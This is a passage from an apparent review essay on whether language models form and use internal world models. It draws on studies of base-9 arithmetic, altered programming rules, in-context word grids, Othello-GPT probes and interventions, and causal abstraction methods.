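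Both methods are correct, and both add in base 10. The language model seems to leave its ordinary arithmetic unchanged, translating the problem into base 10 and the answer back into base 7. For getting right answers, this is as good as changing its internal model. But the altered rule is in the text the language model writes, and nothing suggests that the network itself has switched to adding in base 7.

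Permanently changing the network's own arithmetic would require changing its weights. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model base 9 in this way. The researchers trained it on problems and solutions converted to base 9, then tested it with prompts that never mentioned the base. They caution that accuracy on such a test measures transfer within their own set of problems, not a general change in how the model does arithmetic. For example, a model might learn to add in base 9 but still subtract in base 10. This is plausible because Llama 3 8B uses few of the same neurons for both operations.

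### Programs under altered rules

Programs allow more thorough changes than sums, because the rules of a small programming language fit into a prompt. The mildest change affects only names. A program can use "print" for the function that measures length and "len" for the one that displays text, and still work the same way. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Miceli-Barone and others in which GPT-3 and related models handled swapped names badly, and take this as a sign that these models may understand code only superficially.

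Wu and colleagues instead changed a rule, telling the models that a program was in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from 1 rather than 0. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it correctly predicted 73.5% of outputs under Python's rule but only 24.8% under ThonPy's. Yet it correctly answered 90.9% of simple questions about the new rule, such as which item a given position refers to. When GPT-4 wrote programs for 53 problems whose usual solutions fail in ThonPy, its first-attempt success rate fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy.

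The same researchers found an even wider gap in chess between stating a change and applying it. They swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, but its accuracy in judging the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, little better than guessing, since half were legal.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a complete set of formal rules for the statements and operators of C*, a small language that resembles C. One rule, for instance, gives the result of a "+" with a number on each side. They then altered the rules in two ways. In one version, familiar operators trade meanings, so that + subtracts, − adds, * divides and < means "greater than". In the other, symbols from an ancient script that almost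 never occurs in text replace the operators and keywords.

In the version with swapped operators, a model has to override the usual meaning it learned for the plus sign every time it reads one. Unfamiliar symbols have no learned meaning to override, but the model also gets no help from prior learning and must look up each meaning in the rules.

The researchers tested 11 models. Under the normal rules, the models predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs. Only a few models scored above zero when they had to write out the full execution, and the best reached 35%. Some of the decline would occur under any rules, because longer programs offer more chances for error. Human-written programs had a median of 19 lines, and automatically generated ones had a median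 of 794.

Long outputs may also have been part of the problem. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore set a simpler task with the same language and the same kinds of altered rules. The models only had to predict whether a program would finish or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule was responsible. The researchers made the faulty programs by inserting errors such as division by zero into working ones. When multiplication and division are swapped, 6 * 0 divides by zero and stops the program, while 6 / 0 gives 0.

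The open models that Marinov and colleagues tested did especially badly under both kinds of altered rules. In the earlier experiment, each unfamiliar symbol took up several tokens, which made the prompts much longer. Marinov and colleagues used single-token symbols and the models still struggled, so long answers and multi-token symbols can't fully explain the failures.

Habit is a less certain explanation for the rest. Under the normal rules, a model can ignore the formal notation and still answer correctly, so a high score doesn't show that it can read the notation. Under the altered rules, it has to read the notation, and it may fail only because it can't. However, Thimmaiah and colleagues report that several models did better under the normal rules when the prompt stated those rules, which suggests that these models could use the notation to some extent.

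### Maps learned from the prompt

In all these tests, the prompt states the new rule. Sometimes a model must instead infer how an unfamiliar system works from examples, as a learner might infer base 9 from solved sums. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by placing 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on the squares of a 4-by-4 grid. They then moved repeatedly from one square to a random neighbouring one and listed the words they passed. Llama 3.1 8B received only the list and had to continue it with a word from a square next to that of the last word.

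The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest part of the list and plotted the averages in two dimensions. When the list was long enough, the plot resembled the grid. To measure this without relying on a picture, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It fell as the list grew and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

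A model could also continue the list by finding an earlier occurrence of the last word and copying a word next to it. Park and colleagues calculated how accurate such copying would be. After l words chosen at random from n, the chance that a given word has already occurred is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. For a grid of 25 words, that is about 87% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy followed a different curve, with a slow phase and then a fast one, so copying alone doesn't account for it.

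The grid in the activations may have a simple origin, however. Attention mixes information from earlier words into each word's vector, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Neighbouring words could therefore acquire similar vectors even if the model never inferred that they form a grid. But Park and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the model uses this structure. Changing its activations along the directions in the plot affected its ability to output a neighbouring word.

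They also placed the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The model already represents the days as a circle in their usual order, and this circle remained the most prominent pattern in its activations. The new ring also appeared, but in weaker components. With enough examples, the model still followed the new order. If something similar happens with numbers, a model that adds in base 9 for one prompt would have to keep its stronger knowledge of base 10 from interfering.

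In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can use such a map for anything besides continuing the list. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one version of OLMo 2, all open models, on grids and on words arranged in a line. The models reliably continued the list with a valid word when it was part of their own reply. They often failed when the list was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though only a short stretch of text separated the list from the answer. The map in the activations was about equally accurate in both cases.

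Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it can be read from the activations but plays no causal role in the response. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly require an internal model to play a causal role. The experiment shows that a representation can meet this requirement in one task and fail it in another. The models appear to use the map when continuing the list but mostly not when answering a user, so a researcher who tested only one of these tasks would reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

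In a harder task, the models were given the list and then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as matching each word with the word two squares below it. They had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models got about 40% right, both for this rule and for one that moved a single square down. Naming a random neighbour would score 33% on the single-square rule, so 40% is little evidence that the models used the map. The same score on the two-square rule is better evidence that they sometimes did, because words two squares apart in a straight line never follow each other in the list.

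The researchers then gave each word's coordinates in the prompt. Some of the open models now scored above 75%, so they could work out the rule from the examples. Their main difficulty was using a map they had to form themselves. This may be because the words' vectors reflected the grid less accurately when the words reappeared in the example pairs than they had in the list.

Writing out their reasoning helped the larger commercial models somewhat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did well on some of the tasks with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates, the two Gemini models were almost perfect. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a list, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, but they sometimes failed even though the marking ignored whether they had put the words on the right squares. Both model families date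 from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Joining two models

The word-pair task also tests merging, because answering the question requires both the map and the rule. The open models could often combine a rule with a map spelled out in the prompt, but seldom with one that existed only in their activations. The tests with altered C* also require merging, since the model has to apply the new rules to a program it hasn't seen before. Models have trouble with these tests even though the prompt spells out both the rules and the program. Spelling something out in the prompt evidently helps less when it contradicts what a model learned in training.

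When a model gets a question that needs two skills wrong, it may have made a mistake in one of them rather than failed to combine them. Suppose a model gets 88% of base-9 sums right and predicts the output of 95% of short programs that contain an ordinary addition. If its errors are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty, it should get about 84% right when the programs use base-9 addition instead. Only a lower score would suggest a problem with combining them.

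Liu and colleagues found that this effect can be large. They gave eight reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and counted a pair as solved only if both answers were correct. On the first attempt, the models solved 8.2% of the pairs on average, although the problems didn't require any merging. Four of the models solved the second problem 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first, compared with 36.2% when it didn't, even though the second problem didn't depend on that answer. The prompts also had different instructions, so the included answer may not have caused the improvement. A test of merging should therefore measure each part alone, in prompts that resemble the combined one as closely as possible.

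The kind of error is also informative. For the base-9 program, an answer of 88 would mean that the model used base 10 throughout, and 89 would mean that it applied the new rule to one line but not the next. A model that knew both parts perfectly but made random slips would give these two answers no more often than other wrong ones.

Language models can combine some familiar facts and functions without writing out intermediate steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, combined addition with the starting year of the journal *Polymer* to date one of its volumes. But lists of references contain many dated volumes, so the model had many chances to learn this combination in training. A stricter test would use two facts or functions that appear separately in the training text but never together. To combine them in one forward pass, the model would have to retrieve or compute the first early enough for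 its later layers to use the result.

Timing may be part of the problem with the word grids too. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the map available to earlier layers could help models use it. That would make sense if the map forms only after the layers that would use it have run.

### Can a transformer build on its own new ideas?

Soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, a contributor to an internet forum argued that transformers might be unable to build new models out of old ones as they reason. The author expressed very low confidence in the argument and added in 2023 that readers shouldn't assume the author still believed it. The argument is still useful because it gives a specific reason why this limit might exist.

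On this account, people understand the world by finding small models that fit together and jointly predict what they observe. "Purple" and "jar" combine into a purple jar because their predictions are compatible, but "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other. Such models are much easier to learn and run forwards than backwards. Working out where a given series of steps leads is fairly simple, but finding the first step towards a proof or an invention can be extremely hard. People therefore search through combinations, and can search for longer when a problem is difficult. The program in base 9 is a small example. Running it takes two additions, while finding an input that prints 100 means undoing them in the right order, and a more complicated program might require a search.

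The author suggested that a transformer learns to imitate the beginning of such a search, but that its fixed number of layers limits how long the search can last. Writing ideas down would help only a little. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and it might use most of them to form a new idea and put it into words. On the next forward pass, it might need 30 layers just to recover the idea from the text, leaving too few to develop it. The model could then get only a step or two beyond the concepts in its training text. To go further, it would have to store each new idea in its weights, which don't change while it answers.

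One commenter asked why the remaining 66 layers, or the larger number in a future model, wouldn't be enough. The author agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but thought that an invention might depend on 500 insights, many of which require earlier ones. A different objection was that GPT-3 could answer some questions only when the prompt led it to talk them through, so its own text seemed to be extending its reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that attention multiplies parts of the input by other parts, which works a little like temporary weights, and suggested that GPT-3's success with a few examples might be a form of learning within the prompt. The author doubted that this should be called learning, but accepted that activations can adapt quickly to a new text.

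Evidence supports the objection about talking problems through. Tracing lets models follow programs that they can't execute in one forward pass, and GPT-5 multiplies long numbers far better when it reasons in writing. But these successes don't settle the argument, which was about new ideas. Those may take many layers to recover, whereas a written value such as 16 is easy to reuse.

The word grids come closer to testing that. A layout of arbitrary words is new to the model, and a list of coordinates describes it in text. If recovering a new structure from text used up most of the layers, models should have had difficulty applying a rule to it. Some of the open models managed this most of the time, and the Gemini models almost always did. The models had more trouble turning the random list into a usable map than building on a written map, which is roughly the opposite of what the argument predicts.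 The argument is more consistent with the results for maps that existed only in activations, which the models made little use of.

Some evidence also supports the claim that models run forwards more easily than backwards. Training on execution traces helped Meta's smaller model far more with predicting outputs than with finding inputs. However, the tasks don't require new concepts. A language model with enough room could also find an input by trying several and tracing each forwards.

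GPT-4's progress in base 9 is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. Sixteen examples more than doubled its accuracy without any change to its weights, but base 9 is an old idea that textbooks explain, and the author expected models to manage a step or two. Swapped operators, lists that count from 1 and grids of words also introduce only one new idea at a time. A real test would chain several together. For example, a prompt could define base 9, then an operation defined only in terms of its carries, then a rule for programs that uses this operation, and ask a question that depends on all three. If models with unlimited room to write failed after a fixed number of such steps, however simple each one was, they would have the limit that the argument predicts. If accuracy fell only as fast as expected from errors in the separate steps, there would be no reason to think that the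 weights have to change.

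## What behavioural tests, probes and interventions can show

Most tests of arithmetic, execution prediction and altered rules are behavioural tests, in which researchers ask a model questions and mark its answers. They can do this even with commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Probes, interventions and circuit analysis require access to the network, but researchers can use them to settle questions about how it works that they can't settle by marking its answers.

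### What accuracy leaves open

No finite test can rule out a lookup table that happens to contain all the test's answers. Researchers can make such a table implausible by asking questions that the training text can't have covered, such as sums of ten-digit numbers, or by deliberately removing part of the training data. In *Emergent World Representations*, the original study of the Othello network, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. In games it had never seen, its top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the copy trained on all openings and 93% for an untrained network. This rules out recall of whole games, but not narrow rules that apply to many games.

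A low score is also hard to interpret. The model may have failed because it couldn't read the input format, such as long numbers without commas, or because it had to state a program's output at once, with no room to work through the steps.

A model can also score highly because the test is too easy. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

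### The same state, the same continuations

The behavioural standard that Vafa and colleagues propose is stricter. Histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one. In symbols, a model recovers the world if

Lₘ(s) = L(q)

for every state q and every history s that leads to q. Here Lₘ(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after s, and L(q) is the set that the rules allow from q. A model that is right about every possible next token after every history passes automatically. One that is right about nearly all of them may still fail badly, as the Connect Four program does.

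For example, programs that change a variable x have a finite number of states if x can only be an integer from 0 to 99. "x=2; x=x+3" and "x=5" both leave x at 5, while "x=2; x=x+5" leaves it at 7.

| Next line and its output | After x=2; x=x+3 | After x=5 | After x=2; x=x+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| print(x) gives 5 | possible | possible | impossible |
| print(x * 2) gives 10 | possible | possible | impossible |
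| print(x % 2) gives 1 | possible | possible | possible |
| print(x) gives 3 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Suppose a model always answers print(x) with the last number it has read. After "x=5" it correctly answers 5. After "x=2; x=x+3" it answers 3, although x is again 5. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of compression, because the model gives different answers after two histories that lead to the same state. After "x=2; x=x+5" it answers 5, although x is 7. This is a failure of distinction, because the model treats two different states as one. A test that used only print(x % 2), the remainder on division by 2, would miss this second mistake, because 5 and 7 are both odd.

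A language model trained on real code may also predict different next lines after the first two programs, since someone who writes "x=2; x=x+3" is probably demonstrating addition. This difference reflects the programmer's likely purpose and doesn't mean that the model has the wrong value for x. A code version of the test should therefore compare only the outputs.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers that they trained on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from random walks, and one from routes that were shortest after the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic. A separation is a shortest continuation that distinguishes two states. Distinction recall is the share of real separations that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the model's separations that are real. The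 last column shows how often a model still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
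| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks score almost perfectly on next-turn accuracy, the usual measure (second column, rounded), but only the third can handle detours. The equivalence test, unlike next-turn accuracy, predicted this difference.

The low scores of the first two networks may partly reflect the routes they were trained on. A network trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts a turn as accepted only if its probability is above 1%. This explanation doesn't apply to the third network, which was trained on random walks that include all legal turns and still failed half of the compression tests.

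That test is extremely strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the network failed if it rejected any part of any of them after the other history. If the continuations were 50 turns long, the network would have to accept about 1,500 turns. By the author's calculation, a network that accepted each turn with 99.95% probability, independently of the others, would fail about half the tests. Vafa and colleagues offer some evidence that the errors aren't just random. The street map they reconstructed from the third network's routes contained streets that run in impossible directions or pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

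"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also tests language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seatings that fit all the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating, but when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it recognised this in only 21% of cases. The best score on this second test was 53%, by Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. These models date from 2024 or earlier. They could write out their reasoning, so the result applies to the whole written process, not to a state within one forward pass.

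*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) builds on this work but tests models with adversarial sequences, which avoids having to choose a probability threshold. No version of the test can show whether a network passes it with an algorithm or with a large enough set of heuristics.

### What a probe reads, and what it learns

Researchers can use a probe to look for the state directly, but they have to train the probe, and it may learn the task on its own instead of reading the state from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model older than GPT-3, to tell which of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, applied to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept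 it the same in every sentence. These tags were unrelated to anything ELMo had learned, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right. It hardly improved on the real task, and its high score there is weak evidence about ELMo because it could have learned almost any other labelling as well. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% without much effect on the real ones.

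For sums, a similar control would assign a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of single digits. Linear probes need this check too, because a layer of a large language model has thousands of activations, and a linear function of that many can usually fit any labels to 100 examples. A perfect score on the training pairs would therefore not show that the network represents the sum's last digit. On new pairs, a probe can still predict the real last digit if the network represents it, but it can match a random label only by chance.

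*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the original controls don't resemble the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so a probe does best by memorising tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.5% on the control, only about 20 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, though another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. A control score depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the current word, and any language model has to represent word identity.

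A control is most useful when it imitates the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes did better in all 50 comparisons, so they had detected more than position. Jin and Rinard's altered instructions for the robot served a similar purpose.

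None of these controls shows that a network uses what a probe finds. In the Manhattan experiment, a probe located the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes, but that network treated equivalent histories as equivalent only 10% of the time. Some of this gap arises because the compression test is strict. Even so, the network behaved far less consistently than one would expect of a system that looked up its position on a map before every turn.

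### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information that probes find. The clearest example is still Li, Hopkins and colleagues' experiment on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network with a vocabulary of 60 moves. The best probes with a hidden layer misclassified less than 2% of board squares, compared with at least 25% for a network with random weights. Training had therefore made the board state much easier to decode, but this didn't show that the network used it to predict moves.

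To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, the researchers ran it on an unfinished game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one chosen square. Then they let the network continue. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves, which tended to restore the old board. If the network used the board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the edited board, even if they were illegal in the original game.

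The model's predictions nearly always changed to match the edited board. The researchers counted the predicted moves that were illegal on that board and the legal moves that were missing. The original predictions contained 2.68 such errors on average, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 tests, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so memorised games or rules for familiar positions cannot easily explain this result.

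The probes and edits in this experiment were fairly complex. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, simplified both. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" gave one direction in the activations for each label, so they could change a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed vector. This left 0.10 mistakes per position, about the same as the earlier method, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Adding a fixed vector involves no computation about Othello, so the network itself must have computed which moves the changed square made legal.

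They also found that Othello-GPT doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. In late positions most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average. The network therefore seems to use the board alongside some quicker method, which an intervention on the board alone can't rule out.

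What a network learns also depends on the games it is trained on. Vafa and colleagues applied their equivalence test to Othello-GPT and to a copy trained on about 110,000 championship games. Othello-GPT scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction. The championship copy scored 0% on compression, although Li, Hopkins and colleagues' best probe could identify the state of over 90% of board squares from its activations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the championship copy's moves with other legal ones, it completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for Othello-GPT.

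### Local rules or a parallel algorithm?

Editing the board state inside Othello-GPT shows that the network uses that state, but not how it computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the 2024 report behind Mitchell's account of local rules, examined the computation. In one rule it describes, a move to A4 makes the network shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 aren't empty. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. Linear probes show the same process, with the reading for a square rising and falling from layer to layer before it settles.

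Choosing a legal move seems to work similarly. A move in Othello is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own, and 1,036 such patterns are possible. For 75% of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns containing it, almost without error. They thought a collection of independent rules was more likely than a single compact algorithm, but they couldn't rule out that the network also contains one.

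Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. Trees with at most four questions in a row described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When they replaced these neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

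Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. This difference supports the descriptions, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so other parts of the network must contribute. They also point to separate work on "flip" circuits, which track changes of ownership and don't follow such rules.

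A reader of the 2024 report replied that any algorithm looks like a collection of local rules when a network runs it in parallel. For example, a circuit with few layers can add numbers by having a separate unit check for each possible chain of carries, instead of passing a carry from column to column. Someone who examined those units one at a time would find only narrow rules. Another reader added that the obvious procedure for Othello, which updates the board after every move, can take 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers.

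The first reader suggested counting a set of rules as an algorithm if a short program could generate all of them, for boards or numbers of any size. By this standard, Othello-GPT's pattern detectors look fairly algorithmic, because a few lines of code could list all 1,036 patterns and the network has good detectors for most of them. The rule for A4 looks more like a heuristic, since a program that generated exact rules wouldn't produce one that is sometimes wrong. The same test applies to the range and remainder neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. If the same kind of rule recurs for every range and every last digit, their circuit may be more algorithmic than its individual neurons look.

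### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also write down a complete algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a way to map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

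An interchange intervention tests whether a network responds as a proposed algorithm would when an intermediate value is changed. For example, one algorithm for finding the last digit of the sum of three digits first computes s, the last digit of the first two added together, then adds the third and keeps the last digit. For 7 + 5 + 0, s is 2 and the answer is 2. For 4 + 4 + 2, s is 8. If we run the algorithm on the first sum but set s to 8, it answers 8. We make the same change in the network by activation patching, which here means running it on the first sum but replacing the activations that supposedly hold s with those from the second. The network passes this test if it also answers 8. A different algorithm might first compute t, the last digit of the second and third digits added together. Taking t from the second sum, where it is 6, should change the answer to 3 instead. The interchange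 intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Researchers rarely know in advance which activations hold s, so they usually train the map to make the interventions produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible, then test it on new examples. Most use linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. The definition doesn't require this, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such limit, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Satisfying the definition would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

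Their proof has several assumptions, and two matter most. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, each layer must have some pattern of activations that produces it. The map can then decode the whole input from the activations. When researchers swap in a new value for s, the map can translate the resulting combination back into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. It could do the same for t. The tests succeed in both cases, but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

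Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can train such maps in practice. In their task, a model reads that two people are together and that one of them gives something away, and it has to name the other. With a complex enough map, they reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also reached nearly perfect accuracy throughout the training of a model with 410 million weights, although it began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task.

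One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions at once. So the limit has worked well so far, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it in principle. The interchange accuracy of their linear maps was also sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

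*Parasite Features* (2026) shows a further problem with linear maps. Suppose one neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing, while another direction in the activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A map can use a diagonal direction that mixes the two. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let the first number be the unused neuron's activation, and let the second make the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A singular masculine subject gives (−3, −1), and a singular feminine subject gives (3, −1). Replacing only the masculine subject's component along the diagonal with the feminine subject's turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2), which makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, though the network never uses it. In the same way, a map could make an unused copy of the carry appear to control a sum.

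Testing the map on truly new material gives better protection. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs complete information about the network and its inputs. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. But their other maps did generalise to unseen test examples, so the test set has to differ from the training examples in a relevant way. For sums, one could train the map on some pairs of digits and test it on the rest. It also helps to try the method on a network with random weights. If a map works equally well there, its success comes from the map itself rather than from anything the network has learned.

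The result also affects some interventions more than others. The usual search trains a map to make interventions succeed, so the map can learn to produce the result researchers are looking for. The probes for Othello-GPT were trained only to read the board, not on the moves the network made after an edit. Likewise, the formulas that replaced most neurons in the modular-addition network of Nanda, Chan and colleagues had very little room for a second computation.

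### Can two explanations both be right?

Even without powerful maps, more than one explanation may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

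This weakens any claim that a circuit is the only explanation of how a model adds. The helix and the heuristic neurons in GPT-J may both pass reasonable tests, and so could other, untried accounts. But tiny networks with one simple task may be especially ambiguous, since a short list of inputs can't rule out many candidates. Researchers can check an explanation of a large model in many more ways, such as by comparing it with the model's errors or its behaviour on longer numbers.

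Some alternative explanations are compatible: "the network adds the digits" and a list of what each neuron does can both be true, at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit, and notes that every circuit is then an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Other explanations conflict, such as the Clock and the Pizza, which researchers could tell apart by their scores. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which is sensible as long as an explanation can fail one criterion and still meet the others.

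### The evidence side by side

The table lists one experiment for each combination of method and question, with a dash where there is no good example. Probes reveal little about algorithms, because two different procedures can store the same state. The Othello experiment only partly shows a network mutating a model, because researchers changed the square and the network then carried the consequences through to its moves. Wu, Qiu and colleagues' test in base 9 required the model to make the change itself.

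| | Behaviour | Probes | Interventions | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Against: legal moves after Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed an opening from training | Against: Jin and Rinard read robot states that training never showed | Against: correct moves on boards that no legal game can reach, also in Othello-GPT | For: the modular-addition network of Nanda, Chan and colleagues early in training |
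| Heuristics | For: GPT-J's better results with common numbers, in Razeghi and colleagues | For: wavering readings of squares in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* | For: Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons for one type of sum | For: decision trees in place of neurons, in Singh and colleagues |
| Algorithm | For: at most one error in a million sums, in Quirke and colleagues | – | For: Li, Guo and Andreas restored activations in networks that combine reorderings | For: formulas in place of neurons, in Nanda, Chan and colleagues |
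| Producing a model | Lepori and colleagues asked models to describe the grid behind a list | Board readable in trained but not random networks, in Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Park and colleagues changed Llama's activations for a grid of words | Angle procedure forming before accuracy rose, in Nanda, Chan and colleagues |
| Mutating a model | GPT-4's sums in base 9, in Wu, Qiu and colleagues | – | One changed square in Othello-GPT, in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | – |
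| Merging models | New programs under altered rules, in Thimmaiah and colleagues | – | Anthropic's researchers swapped a last-digit feature in a reference to *Polymer* | – |
| Reasoning over a model | Detours in Manhattan, in Vafa and colleagues | Weak signs of the robot's future state, in Jin and Rinard | Wu, Geiger and Millière changed the first value in a chain of assignments | Tang and colleagues traced answers about boxes to a removal tag |
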